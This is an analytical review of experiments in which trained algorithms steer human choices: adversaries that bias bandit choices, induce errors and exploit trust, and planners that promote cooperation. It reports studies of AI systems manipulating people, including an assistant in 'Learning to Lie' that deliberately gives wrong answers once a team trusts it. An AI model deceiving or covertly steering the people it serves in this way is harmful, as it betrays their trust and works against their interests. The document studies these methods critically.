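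Neural networks can model human choices without a preset learning formula. In the bandit study of people with and without depression, Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues reported that their recurrent network predicted choices better than the reinforcement-learning models they used for comparison. Such a network can learn alternation and other patterns that attractions can't express. Much larger networks now exist, such as Centaur, a language model trained further on records of human choices. LaFollette and colleagues note that such models are hard to interpret and often generalise poorly outside their training data. Poor generalisation could matter a good deal for steering, because an algorithm that succeeds in steering someone leads her into situations that may be rare in the recorded data.

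## The first view: a person whose learning is modelled can be steered

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan argued that manipulating choices efficiently requires a model that generalises to unusual inputs, so attempting manipulation is a good way to test how much a model captures. Their 2020 experiments are the best evidence that an algorithm with a model of how people learn can steer them toward an outcome that someone else has picked. Their method contained no theory of learning, and the steering agent was trained only on simulated people.

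### Building the adversary

Dezfouli and colleagues call the steering agent the adversary. They train it by reinforcement learning, a term that here refers to a method for training machines, not to how people learn. The adversary tries actions, receives a score, and shifts toward the actions that scored well. The adversaries for the bandit task trained for between 100,000 and 900,000 iterations, which would have been far too slow with real people.

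So the researchers built a stand-in by training a recurrent neural network to predict each person's next choice, using records of people who had done the task without an adversary. On every trial, the network receives the person's last choice, the reward it brought and whatever is on the screen. It uses these to update its internal state, a short list of numbers that summarises what the person has done and received so far. It then converts the state into a probability for each possible choice. The scores in reinforcement learning or EWA play a similar role, but a theorist decided in advance what each score means.

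Training lowers the sum of −log π over all recorded choices, where π is the probability the network assigned to the choice the person made. A choice assigned probability 0.8 adds 0.22 to the sum, and one assigned probability 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident wrong predictions increase the sum much more than accurate ones.

These networks are tiny. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan tried 3, 5, 8 and 10 cells, each of which holds one number of the internal state, and kept the size that best predicted held-out data. *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* lists 10 cells for the bandit task, 8 for a task about holding back a response, and 3 for the trust game. Ten was the largest size they tried, so a bigger network might have predicted bandit choices better.

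The finished network is the learner model, and its weights stay fixed from this point. The adversary then trains against it in place of a person. On each trial the adversary receives the learner model's internal state and chooses what happens next, for example which option will give a reward. The adversary scores a point if the learner model then does what the designers want. Training maximises the total over the whole task, so the adversary can learn to give up a point on one trial to gain more later. For the bandit task, Dezfouli and colleagues trained the adversary under 18 combinations of settings, tested each at nine stages with 2,000 simulated games per test, and kept the version with the highest bias.

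Finally, real people make the choices instead of the learner model. The model now receives each volunteer's choice and reward and updates its internal state, and the adversary uses that state to set the next reward.

### Closed loop, open loop and the budget

An adversary that follows the person in this way is called closed-loop, because her choices feed back into its decisions. An open-loop adversary trains on the same learner model, but in use it gets no information about how a particular person is responding. It therefore can't correct itself when someone responds unexpectedly, as a closed-loop adversary can, but it can run where nobody is recording responses.

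In the bandit task, the program held the adversary to Dan and Loewenstein's 25 rewards per option. Once an option had been assigned 25 rewards, it got no more. If it had been assigned only 20 by trial 95, the program gave it one on each of the last five trials. The adversary also had to assign rewards before each choice, so it couldn't withdraw one after seeing what the person picked.

| | Bandit | Go/no-go | Trust game |
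|---|---|---|---|
| People whose choices trained the learner model | 484 | 770 | 232 |
| What the adversary set | Which options paid | Which picture came next | How much of the investment to return |
| Type of control | Closed loop | Open loop | Closed loop |
| Limit on the adversary | 25 rewards per option in 100 trials | 35 no-go pictures in 350 trials | Five possible repayments in each of 10 rounds |
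| People who faced an adversary | 157 | 139 | 209 and 155 |

### The bandit task

Dezfouli and colleagues first tested their method on 1,000 simulated players that follow Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a player moves the estimated value of the option it picked toward the reward it got. They trained a learner model on these players' choices without building the Q-learning rule into it, and then trained an adversary against the learner model. The adversary achieved a bias of 73.8 per cent against the learner model and almost the same, 73.4 per cent, against the Q-learning players. Dan and Loewenstein had reached 70 per cent in their simulations with a network trained directly on the Q-learning rule.

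The learner model for the experiment with people came from choices that Dan and Loewenstein had published. The researchers recruited 157 new volunteers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each volunteer chose between a left and a right square, then saw a smiling face for a reward or a sad face for none. On average they picked the target square 70 per cent of the time, significantly more often than chance (*p* < 0.001).

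Against the learner model, the same adversary achieved 76.4 per cent. Measured from 50 per cent, it gained 26.4 points in simulation and 20 with people, so roughly three quarters of the effect carried over. That is a good result for an agent that had never played a human, though in the rehearsal there was hardly any loss. People's responses also varied widely around the average. George and colleagues, who analysed adversarial agents in a bandit task and a go/no-go task, class 36 per cent of subjects as resistant.

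A high bias need not mean a large loss for the person. Each square holds 25 rewards, so anyone who picked the same square a hundred times would collect exactly 25, whichever square it was and however the adversary timed the rewards. The target was therefore no worse than the alternative in this task. The experiment measured how far the adversary could move people's choices, not whether they earned less as a result.

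### How the adversary used its rewards

Against people, the adversary places a reward behind the target when the person is likely to pick the target, and behind the other option when she is unlikely to pick that option. Suppose she is 95 per cent likely to pick the target on a trial. A reward behind the other option then has a 5 per cent chance of reaching her. If the adversary could place all 25 of that option's rewards on trials like this, she would get about one of them. On trials when she was less likely to pick the target and tried the other option, she would find no reward.

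Dezfouli and colleagues looked at simulated games to see how the adversary does this. In one, it begins by rewarding the target trial after trial. Once the learner model has settled on the target, the adversary starts to "burn" the other option's rewards, as the researchers put it, by assigning them to trials where they will go unseen. It also starts rewarding the target only now and then, which psychologists call partial reinforcement. This barely changes the learner model's choices and saves rewards for later. When the learner model strays to the other option, the adversary briefly rewards the target more often to bring it back.

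In another simulated game, the learner model tends to alternate between options. After it tries the other option and gets nothing, it usually returns to the target on the next trial. The adversary exploits this habit by putting a reward behind the other option on that trial, so the learner model usually misses it.

The adversary trained on Q-learning players instead gave the target only a few rewards in the first half and the other option none, which was enough to keep the probability of a target choice at around 70 to 80 per cent. Later it used up the other option's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose it, and rewarded the target more often to offset any the player did find. Each adversary did much worse against the kind of learner it had not trained on.

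These descriptions come from simulations in which the learner model stands in for a person. They show what the adversary had learned to do, but not whether each volunteer who reached 70 per cent got there in the same way. The average result makes it likely that the tactics worked on many of the volunteers.

### Inducing mistakes

The second experiment used a go/no-go task, with no rewards. People pressed the space bar when they saw a go picture, such as an orange circle, and held back when they saw a no-go picture, such as a blue triangle. Go pictures made up 90 per cent of the 350 trials, so pressing became a habit and people sometimes pressed when they shouldn't have. (One sentence of the paper mistakenly gives the proportion as 90 per cent no-go.) The adversary controlled only when the 35 no-go pictures appeared, and it aimed to cause as many errors as possible, whether wrong presses or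 missed ones.

This open-loop adversary used only the trial number and the count of each type of picture so far to produce a probability that the next picture would be a go picture. Dezfouli and colleagues ran it inside each volunteer's web browser because the trials followed one another too quickly for messages to travel to a server and back.

People made an average of 11.7 errors against the adversary and 9.5 when the no-go pictures appeared at random, a difference of 2.2 errors in 350 trials, or 23 per cent. Dezfouli and colleagues acknowledge that this may look modest, but argue that the task is so simple that any significant change is an achievement. Their argument is fair up to a point, since the adversary could vary only one thing and had no information about the person doing the task.

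People in the random condition made more errors on no-go pictures as the task went on, so the adversary spread these pictures through the task but put more of them toward the end. Clustering them all at the end would have kept people alert for a short stretch and probably reduced their errors.

The method found a weakness without any rewards, which supports the claim that it is general. But this weakness looks more like a lapse of attention late in a dull task than like learning from past payoffs, so it gives less support to the claim that steering depends on modelling how a person learns.

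### The trust game

In the trust game, the volunteers were the investors and the adversary was the trustee. If an investor sends *x* of her 20 units and gets *r* back, she ends the round with 20 − *x* + *r* units and the trustee with 3*x* − *r*.

Game theory predicts that if both players care only about money and everyone knows it, the investor will never send anything. The trustee will return nothing in the last round, so the investor will send nothing in that round. The trustee then has no future trust to protect in the ninth round and will return nothing there either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real people do invest, and they adjust to how the trustee treats them. The researchers first had 232 people play against a trustee that chose its repayments at random. They generally invested more after a round in which they got a larger share back. The paper calls this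 the "random investor" condition, which is a slip, because the investors were human and the trustee was random.

Because of that reaction, a selfish trustee has to repay enough to attract investment but little enough to profit from it. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary, called MAX, to earn as much as it could over the ten rounds. They trained another, called FAIR, to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. FAIR was scored only in the last round, when it lost a point for every unit of difference between the two totals.

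MAX played against 209 people. It opened with high repayments, cut them sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. If an investor sent very little at first, it repaid up to 75 per cent. On an investment of 4 units, that means returning 9 of the 12 units it received, so the investor gains 5 units and MAX keeps only 3. MAX earned significantly more than both the random trustee and FAIR.

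Beating the random trustee is not very hard, however. It is equally likely to return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of what it receives, so it returns half on average. A trustee that always returned a quarter would earn more, unless investors cut their investments by more than a third in response. Dezfouli and colleagues didn't test a fixed rule like this, so their comparison can't show how much of MAX's advantage came from winning people's trust and how much came from keeping more of the money.

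FAIR played against 155 people. The two players earn the same in a round if *r* = 2*x* − 10. If the investor invests 10 units, the trustee has to return 10 of the 30 units, and each player gets 20. If the investor invests 20, the trustee has to return half of the 60 units, and each gets 30. For an investment below 5 the formula gives a negative number, so the investor ends the round ahead even if the trustee keeps everything. Getting people to invest more therefore helps FAIR equalise earnings, and it learned to do that. It repaid generously in the early rounds when investments were low, and later repaid in proportion to the investment. People invested more as the rounds went on. (The paper calls these investments "repayments", another slip, since investors don't repay anything.) The gap between the players' total earnings was significantly smaller than with the random trustee or with MAX.

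FAIR's success matters for the first view because it shows that the method isn't tied to one aim. Both adversaries used the same learner model and differed only in how they were scored. Dezfouli and colleagues stress that their framework can serve cooperative ends as well as hostile ones.

They report these comparisons as significance tests and plot the amounts. For the trust game they name the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired measurements, but the groups contain different people and differ in size. This is probably another slip, because they used the rank-sum test, which suits separate groups, for the go/no-go task. Both adversaries did slightly worse with people than with the learner model.

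### Covariate shift

Dezfouli and colleagues discuss a likely reason that adversaries do less well against real people than in simulation. A learner model is trained on data from people who played without an adversary. A successful adversary leads people into sequences of events that are rare in this data, so the model may predict their behaviour poorly. This is covariate shift, the loss of accuracy when a model is used in situations unlike those in its training data.

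In the trust game, the longer a sequence of repayments is, the fewer examples of it the data contains. A trustee might return at least 75 per cent in each of the first three rounds and at most 25 per cent in each of the next three. If it chose at random among the five possible repayments, it would meet each of these six conditions with probability 2/5 and follow the whole pattern in about 0.4 per cent of games, or roughly one of the 232. A learner model trained on these games therefore has to guess how people react to a trustee who turns from generous to mean after three rounds, mostly from games in which the trustee behaved differently.

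Adversarial training makes the problem worse because it rewards the adversary for exploiting errors in the model as well as weaknesses in people. If the learner model wrongly predicts that people will keep investing after several low repayments, an adversary trained against it will learn to repay little. It will score well in simulation, but people will stop investing in the real game. Such errors may account for some of the 6.4 points lost in the bandit task.

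Dezfouli and colleagues also offer a plainer explanation, that the people whose data trained the learner model came from a different pool than the people who faced the adversary. In the Q-learning simulation, where both groups followed the same rule, the adversary lost only 0.4 points. This result doesn't show which explanation is right, because the Q-learning players were also much easier to copy than people.

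The researchers kept the networks small to limit the problem, reasoning that a small network is less likely to make wild predictions in unfamiliar situations. They also propose a remedy they did not try. A designer could test the adversary on people, add the new data to the old, retrain the learner model, train a new adversary against it, and repeat until people behave as intended. They conjecture that this process will often converge. If they are right, someone who can keep running experiments on the same population is in a much stronger position than the researchers were, because they tested each adversary on people only after training had ended.

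### Volunteers, stakes and comparison groups

All the volunteers in the three experiments came from Mechanical Turk and were paid 40 cents for taking part. In the bandit task a missed reward cost only a cent, so volunteers had little reason to study the other square's pattern or to check it again after a few disappointments. In the trust game each unit was worth one cent, so an investor who kept all her money for ten rounds would have earned a bonus of two dollars, still a small sum. The go/no-go task paid no bonus, so errors didn't reduce anyone's pay. People with more at stake might explore more or get suspicious sooner, but they might also learn faster from rewards and so be easier to steer. The experiments don't show which would happen.

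In the go/no-go analysis, Dezfouli and colleagues kept only people with fewer than 32 errors, both when they trained the learner model and when they tested the adversary. Online studies often exclude people who aren't paying attention, but this adversary was trying to cause errors, so anyone it pushed over the limit would have been dropped from the results. The exclusion probably makes the effect look smaller than it was, and it means the result applies to fairly careful participants. In the bandit task and the trust game, the researchers kept everyone, including any volunteers who clicked without thinking. Selection doesn't explain the 70 per cent bias in the bandit task, because people who chose squares at random would have pulled the average toward 50.

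The comparison groups are a weaker point. For the trust game and the go/no-go task, the researchers collected the data without an adversary first and the data with an adversary later. They don't describe assigning people to the two conditions at random, so a change in who was working on Mechanical Turk could account for part of a difference. This matters most for the 2.2 extra errors in the go/no-go task, since the effect is small. The bandit task had no comparison group, only the 50 per cent benchmark. If people mildly prefer one side of the screen and that side was the target, some of the bias would have been there without the adversary. A side preference could hardly explain 20 points, but a group that received its rewards at random times would have shown how much of the bias the adversary caused.

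These points limit how far the central result for the bandit task reaches, but they don't undo it. The effect is large, the sample is reasonable and the rule of 25 rewards prevents the obvious kinds of cheating. Dezfouli called the research "theoretical" and its implications "potentially quite staggering" when CSIRO, the Australian science agency where he worked, announced the findings (CSIRO, 2021). "Theoretical" fits what the team did, which was to steer volunteers for a few minutes in games built for the purpose, but his comment about the implications is a forecast.

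### Follow-ups since 2020

No one seems to have published a direct replication of the three experiments with new volunteers. The most closely related work is a competition that Dan and Loewenstein announced in 2019. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* reports that 3,521 people in the competition faced algorithms bound by the same limit of 25 rewards per side. Dezfouli and colleagues published their data and code, so others can reanalyse the volunteers' behaviour.

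*Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the framework to language models instead of people. The study collected choices from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 in the trust game and in the bandit task, which was presented as a space explorer's search for gold on two planets. It then trained a learner model and an adversary for each. In the bandit task without an adversary, GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 explored briefly, then settled on one planet after it gave a reward and rarely left it. People switched much more, especially after several trials without a reward. A player that commits so early is presumably easy to keep on the target if its first reward comes from there, and hard to move there otherwise. The study shows that the method doesn't require a human learner, but it adds no evidence about people, and newer language models may behave differently.

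The closest follow-up with people, *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), studied trust in advice rather than rewards. In a laboratory, 25 teams of three university students each played 25 rounds of a trivia game with an AI assistant. In each round, players first answered a question alone, then saw the assistant's answer, discussed it, and divided influence points among themselves and the assistant. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right, so it did better when it knew whom to trust.

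For the first ten rounds the assistant was honest and right 75 per cent of the time. In each of the last 15 it chose whether to give a right or a wrong answer, aiming to lower the team's score. When it lied, it backed the wrong answer given by the player who had been most accurate so far, which made the lie more plausible. Like the selfish trustee in the trust game, it could do damage only while people still trusted it, and each exposed lie reduced that trust.

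To plan ahead, the assistant needed a model of how trust changes, and Musaffar and colleagues compared two. One, from research on how people trust robots, treats trust as a random quantity whose average is (1 + *w*ₛ*n*ₛ) / (2 + *w*ₛ*n*ₛ + *w*ᶠ*n*ᶠ), where *n*ₛ and *n*ᶠ count the assistant's right and wrong answers and the two weights set how strongly each counts. With both weights at 1, eight right answers and two wrong ones give an average trust of 9/12, or 0.75. Three more wrong answers lower it to 9/15, or 0.6. The other model is a small neural network that uses the last five rounds to predict how players will divide their points. With either model, the assistant simulated future rounds and picked the answer predicted to cause the most harm overall.

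Twelve teams faced the assistant with the trust formula, and 13 faced the one with the neural network. In both groups, average scores were lower than in the honest rounds. The drop was significant for the neural network (*p* < 0.01) but not for the formula (*p* = 0.12), and the network did significantly more damage (*p* < 0.05). In the version published the following year, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) write that the formula is not much worse than the network at predicting how people rate their teammates.

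Like the 2020 experiments, this one trained a model on little data and still moved a result in the intended direction, this time with people who sat in the same room and could talk to one another. But Musaffar and colleagues did not test an assistant that suddenly gave more wrong answers and chose its lies at random, which would also hurt a team that had learned to rely on it. The difference between the two groups is better evidence that the model mattered, but the groups had only 12 and 13 teams.

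The setting also helped the attacker, because the planner needs feedback on who was right in each round, and in a trivia game everyone finds out immediately. Musaffar and colleagues point out that real tasks often have delayed or ambiguous outcomes, which would deprive their assistant of this information. Delay would also hurt the team, because the players would take longer to find out that the assistant was lying.

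## The second view: the same methods can help groups cooperate

Dezfouli and colleagues trained one of their trustees to equalise earnings. Researchers at Google DeepMind, an AI company, later used similar methods to train social planners for group games.

The games are social dilemmas. The group does best if everyone contributes to a common good, but each member earns more by keeping her own money and benefiting from others' contributions. People usually contribute a good deal at first, then less and less as they learn that free riding earns them more. A planner has to arrange the game so that they learn to keep contributing.

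### The shared recipe

Koster and Balaguer, who led the Democratic AI study, list the 2020 adversaries among the approaches their procedure builds on. They followed the same steps with a planner in place of the adversary. They built simulated players from recorded games, trained the planner on groups of them, and tested it on new volunteers. The volunteers also played under rules that the researchers had written by hand.

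Each simulated player was a recurrent network with 16 memory cells. After every round it received each group member's coins, contribution and payout, and predicted how much one of them would contribute next. The planner's goal was to win votes, so the researchers also needed a model of voting. In pilot games, people's votes depended mostly on how much they received relative to what they started with, so the simulated players voted the same way. The planner trained on about ten million simulated games.

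The researchers then repeated the cycle, adding games that people had played under earlier versions of the planner. Dezfouli and colleagues had proposed this remedy for covariate shift but had not tried it.

Two later studies used the same recipe with other games.

| | Dividing an investment | Recommending links | Managing a shared pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in a group | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Rounds | 10 under each rule | 15 | 40 |
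| What the planner set | Each player's share of the proceeds | Which links to suggest making or breaking | How much each player received from the pool |
| Goal in training | Votes for the planner's rule | Players' capital and the quality of the recommendations | Total amount that players kept |
| Simulated players | Recurrent networks | A formula fitted to recorded choices | Recurrent networks |
| Pay | Up to £8 for 20 to 30 minutes | $11.79 on average for 26.5 minutes | About £15 an hour |

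### Dividing the proceeds of an investment

In the Democratic AI game, four players receive coins each round and choose how many to put into a joint project. The experimenters multiply the total by 1.6 and use a rule to divide it among the players. One player, the head, always gets 10 coins a round. The other three, the tail players, each get 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the group.

Suppose the tail players get 2 coins each and everyone contributes everything. The 16 coins in the project grow to 25.6. Koster and Balaguer took three rules from political philosophy for dividing the 25.6 coins.

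- The strict egalitarian rule gives everyone an equal share, 6.4 coins. Each coin a player contributes brings her back only 0.4, so she does better to contribute nothing.
- The libertarian rule returns 1.6 times what each player put in, which is 16 coins for the head and 3.2 for each tail player. Free riding no longer pays, but the head stays five times as rich as the others.
- The liberal egalitarian rule pays in proportion to the fraction of her coins that a player contributes. Everyone contributed everything, so each gets 6.4. But the head has put in 10 coins to get 6.4 back, and she would do better to keep them. If she does, only 6 coins go into the project and each tail player gets 3.2.

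People's behavior largely matched this arithmetic. Contributions fell over time under the strict egalitarian rule and rose under the libertarian one. Under the liberal egalitarian rule the tail players soon learned to contribute, but the head's contributions stayed flat.

The planner trained against the liberal egalitarian rule, because that rule had beaten all the others in a large family of hand-written rules when simulated players voted. Real groups then played ten rounds under the planner's rule and ten under one of its rivals, in varying order, and voted on which to play again for more money. The planner's rule won 66.2 per cent of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8 per cent against the libertarian rule and 54.5 per cent against the liberal egalitarian rule. (The paper gives 2,508 participants for this experiment, but the votes it reports add up to 3,260.) Against the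 liberal egalitarian rule, the planner's rule won 64.5 per cent of the votes when everyone started with the same amount, but 47.4 per cent in the groups with the most unequal starting amounts, which is no better than a tie.

Like the liberal egalitarian rule, the planner's rule rewards players for the fraction of their coins they contribute, so it helps those who start with little. But it returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half of their coins. This penalty for free riding probably explains much of the rule's appeal, since the groups had both high earnings and fairly low inequality.

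Another experiment tested whether the planner needed human data. The researchers trained a second planner on simulated players who had learned to maximise their own earnings instead of imitating people. When players started out unequal, this planner gave most of the money to the three tail players, who formed the majority. The head player soon stopped contributing and everyone lost, including the tail players. Of 736 people who tried both planners, 57.2 per cent preferred the one trained on imitations of people. When players started out equal, the two planners did about equally well.

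Koster and Balaguer also trained 61 former players for about an hour to divide the money themselves, and paid them £2 for every vote they won. New players gave the algorithm 62.4 per cent of their votes. The human referees responded less than the algorithm to what people contributed, and in particular gave too little to tail players who contributed generously from the little they had.

### Recommending links in a network

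*Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) uses a game in which each of 16 players is linked to some of the others, called neighbours. In every round, each player either cooperates or defects. Cooperating costs a player 0.05 for each neighbour and gives each neighbour 0.10. The planner sees the network and everyone's latest choice, then recommends links to make or break, which players can accept or reject.

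The simulated players here were much simpler than neural networks. Each player's probability of cooperating depended on how many neighbours it had, the number and share of those neighbours that had cooperated, and a disposition that varied between players. McKee and colleagues fitted this formula to the behaviour of people who had played without the trained planner.

They compared the trained planner with three others. The first never recommended a change. The second picked 30 per cent of all possible links at random and recommended reversing them. The third separated defectors from cooperators and linked cooperators with one another, as earlier research had suggested. Across all the groups, 69.5 per cent of players cooperated at the start.

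| Planner | People (groups) | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| No changes to the network | 176 (11) | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations | 208 (13) | 57.0% |
| Clustering cooperators | 176 (11) | 61.2% |
| Trained planner | 208 (13) | 77.7% |

Cooperation rose under only one of the four planners, the trained one. This planner almost always recommended linking two cooperators and breaking the link between two defectors. Early in the game it often recommended linking a cooperator and a defector, but later it increasingly recommended separating them. Most cooperators ended up in a well-connected core. Defectors tended to be at the edge of the network, with few neighbours, nearly all of whom cooperated.

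Under the trained planner, cooperation rose even though defectors earned, on average, at least as much as cooperators. For example, a defector whose four neighbours all cooperate gets 0.40 a round and pays nothing, while a cooperator with ten neighbours, eight of whom cooperate, gets 0.80 and pays 0.50, which leaves her 0.30. The result doesn't fit earlier researchers' explanation that defectors reform because cooperators cut them off and defecting stops being profitable. A player who learned only from her own payoffs would have had little reason to change. McKee and colleagues suggest that people were responding to fairness or conformity, since a defector with cooperative neighbours sees cooperation all around her.

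Follow-up experiments tested this explanation and found that the planner's success depended on who was linked to whom, and when. McKee and colleagues wrote an "encouragement" rule that copied the planner's pattern, using only the players' choices and the round number. For example, it recommended breaking a link between a cooperator and a defector with probability 4.8 per cent in the first round and 72.2 per cent in the last. With 224 new people in 14 groups, this rule did about as well as the trained planner. Cooperation fell under another planner that produced about as many links as the trained one but ignored who had cooperated, and it collapsed under one that made as many links as possible.

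These follow-ups also address a weakness in the main comparison. The simulated players were fitted to data from groups that played under the three simpler planners, so those groups must have played before the final planner existed. People recruited later might have been more cooperative for some other reason, but the planner that ignored people's choices was also tested later, and it failed.

### Managing a shared pool

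The third study, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), gave the planner control of a shared resource. A pool begins with 200 units, and the planner decides how much to give each of four players. Players keep some of what they receive and return the rest to the pool, where the returned amount is increased by 40 per cent. The pool can never hold more than 200 units, and the game ends if it runs out.

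If the planner hands out the whole pool, each player gets 50 units. If they all return 36 and keep 14, the pool gets back 144 × 1.4 = 201.6, and the group can go on like this forever. Players who keep more gain more in the short run, but the pool shrinks.

The researchers began with two simple rules. The equal rule gives everyone the same amount, which invites free riding. The proportional rule gives each player a share equal to her share of what players returned in the previous round. A player who returns nothing receives nothing in the next round, so she has nothing to return and can't rejoin the game. A mixed rule averages the two.

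Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, an earlier version of the paper, put the first training set at 537 games, some of them under a prototype of the planner. In the first experiment, 40 groups then played under each of the four rules:

- Under the equal rule, 5 per cent of games lasted all 40 rounds.
- Under the mixed rule, 30 per cent did, always with all four players still in.
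- Under the proportional rule, 60 per cent did, but never with all four.
- Under the planner, 65 per cent did, and in 55 per cent of these all four players were still in.

Players under the planner kept about 150 per cent more than players under the proportional rule, the best of the other rules, and divided it more equally. The planner was only slightly better than the mixed rule at keeping everyone in the game. About 36 per cent of its games finished with all four players, compared with 30 per cent under the mixed rule.

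When the pool was full, the planner shared it fairly equally. When it was low, the planner favoured players who returned a lot and gave nothing to those who didn't. But it usually left a player out for only one to five rounds and then made her a generous offer, so that she could start returning units again. The proportional rule penalises a player forever for a single lapse, while the equal rule has no penalty for lapses.

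The researchers derived a simpler rule from this pattern that mixes the equal and proportional rules. The weight on equal shares is (*R*/200)²², where *R* is the size of the pool. The weight is 1 when the pool is full, 0.32 at 190 units, and below 0.01 at 160 units. The rule therefore rewards contributors until the pool is almost full, and only then shares equally.

In a second experiment, players earned about as much under this rule as under the planner, and their earnings were more equal. Koster and colleagues then trained a new planner on 990 games. Players earned more in total under the new planner than under the simple rule, but again less equally. In questionnaires, players clearly preferred the simple rule. They found it fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again.

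A final experiment gave people time to adjust by having groups play three games in a row under either the new planner or the proportional rule. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the planner and fell under the proportional rule, even though players under that rule had read exactly how much they could keep without shrinking the pool. *How experience affects sustainable behavior when sharing a common pool resource* (2026) reports that most people struggle to learn to act sustainably even when their partners are willing to cooperate, partly because the dynamics are hard to learn. A planner may help by making those dynamics easier to handle.

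Simpler nudges seem to wear off. In *From self-interest to collective action*, Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025) gave people in a shared-resource game a default amount to take. A low default reduced what people took and a high one increased it, but both effects faded, and the low default's effect faded faster. Unlike the planner, a default doesn't adjust to what people do.

### A partner that signals

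An algorithm can also help people cooperate by playing alongside them. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 algorithms for repeated two-player games. The best, S++, cooperated well with copies of itself. It and a human partner reached the mutually cooperative outcome in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds, and pairs of people did no better.

S++ has no model trained on human choices. It computes a set of strategies from the game's payoffs, such as offering a particular deal and punishing a partner who breaks it. It also keeps an aspiration level, which is its estimate of the payoff per round it can achieve. It picks a strategy that could reach this level, follows it for several rounds, and then moves the aspiration toward the average payoff it earned. If the aspiration was 3, the average payoff was 1 and the update gives the new result a weight of 0.2,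 the aspiration falls to 2.6, and strategies that could earn 2.6 but not 3 become eligible.

Crandall and colleagues then added messages and called the result S#. At the start of each round, both players could send messages from a fixed list. S# announced the moves its current strategy would make, and it favoured strategies that fitted its partner's latest proposal. In the last of three studies, 66 people played three games with each other and with S#, without knowing whether their partner was a person or S#. Messages roughly doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#.

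The messages helped the players settle into cooperation sooner. Once S# was cooperating, it rarely stopped, and it generally did what it had announced. Many people broke off cooperation or failed to keep their word, and breaking off nearly always cost them money. Crandall and colleagues estimate that if people had kept cooperating and kept their word as reliably as S#, two people would have cooperated almost as often as two copies of S# did.

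The advantage largely disappears without messages. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* reports that S# often fails to cooperate with people when it can't communicate with them in words.

S# also differs from the planners in that it tries to earn a high payoff for itself. In simulations, S++ first tried to bully a copy of itself and turned to fair strategies only when that failed. It kept bullying a learning algorithm that gave in. A person who gives in easily might therefore not get a fair deal from S#.

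### Who chooses the goal

The researchers chose the goal in all of these studies, and the choice affected who gained. Democratic AI gives the players the most say in that choice, because their votes set the planner's goal. But the researchers still decided who could vote and that a simple majority would be enough.

In the four unequal conditions, 77 per cent of tail players but only 22 per cent of head players preferred the planner's rule to the libertarian one. Koster and Balaguer acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority", but argue that it is less acute in their game because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged. They suggest building protections for minorities into the planner's goal. If the majority started out rich, the same method could learn to favour the rich.

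The shared-pool study shows that a planner can achieve its goal and still not be what people want. Koster and colleagues trained the second planner to raise total earnings, with no weight on how the players divided them. It did, but players preferred the rule under which they earned a little less in total and shared it more equally.

In *Deep mechanism design*, a review by several of the same researchers, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) write that training an algorithm on votes captures only a limited form of democracy, because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. Koster and Balaguer likewise present their method as a way to design policies, and say that elected people should decide whether to adopt them.

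### What participants knew and could refuse

Volunteers in all three planner studies gave informed consent to take part, but they knew different amounts about the planner. In the Democratic AI study, players learned each rule by playing under it and did not know whether the referee was a person or an algorithm. Koster and Balaguer concede that players might have preferred human referees if they had known. The 62.4 per cent vote shows that people liked the algorithm's decisions, but not that they agreed to let an algorithm make them.

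McKee and colleagues gave players more control by letting them reject any recommendation. They also suggest letting people opt out of dealing with the algorithm altogether. The right to reject protects players only to a degree, because each player judges one link at a time while the planner arranges the whole network.

In the later shared-pool experiments, players read a short description of the "manager" before they began. For the simple rules, it explained how the manager would share out the pool. For the trained planner, it gave only the goal, which was to help all players make as much money as possible. Players may also have preferred the simple rule partly because they had been told how it worked. The experiment can't separate the effect of this explanation from the effect of the rule itself.

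The simple rules offer a way to address the problem of consent, because a community could read such a rule, argue about it and reject it before anyone used it. The encouragement rule is a short table of probabilities, and the pool rule is one formula. Both did about as well as the planners they came from, though the second pool planner later earned players somewhat more. People could then use the planner to find rules and wouldn't have to live under a neural network they can't inspect.

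### Unfamiliar and strategic players

Planners performed nearly as well with real players as with simulated ones. In the shared-pool study, simulated games closely predicted how much people would earn, how equal their earnings would be, and how long the pool would last. They also predicted that the simple rule would do well, although the training data included no such rule.

The test conditions were favourable, however, because the simulated players were trained on games played by people from the same kind of online platform as those who later faced the planner. Koster and colleagues recruited only in the UK and the US and collected no demographic data, so they can't say whether the planner works better for some groups than others. They also note that success in a stylised game doesn't guarantee success in a more complex setting. Tacchetti and colleagues add that imitation models can't predict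 when a whole group will shift from one stable pattern of behaviour to another, as when enough people own telephones for everyone else to want one.

A player who understands the planner could also try to take advantage of it. This is easy to work out for the simple pool rule, because its formula is known. If one player keeps all 50 of her units while the other three return 36 each, the pool falls to 151, and she gets almost nothing in the next round. If the others then return everything, the pool fills up again, the rule goes back to equal shares, and she receives another 50. Over the two rounds she has made 50 units and the others have made 14 each. If everyone had cooperated, each would have made 28. The trick fails if the others don't refill the pool, because she continues to receive almost nothing.

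Players in the experiments had read that the manager would give to everyone when the pool was nearly full, and the rule still did well. That is some evidence that ordinary volunteers don't exploit the rule enough to ruin it. But nobody has shown that it would still work with people who had studied it, or who could gain much more than a few pounds. Tacchetti and colleagues say that neither the trained rules nor the process that produces them is guaranteed to withstand strategic behaviour. They cite a simulated economy in which the players learned to pay less tax by moving income between tax years.

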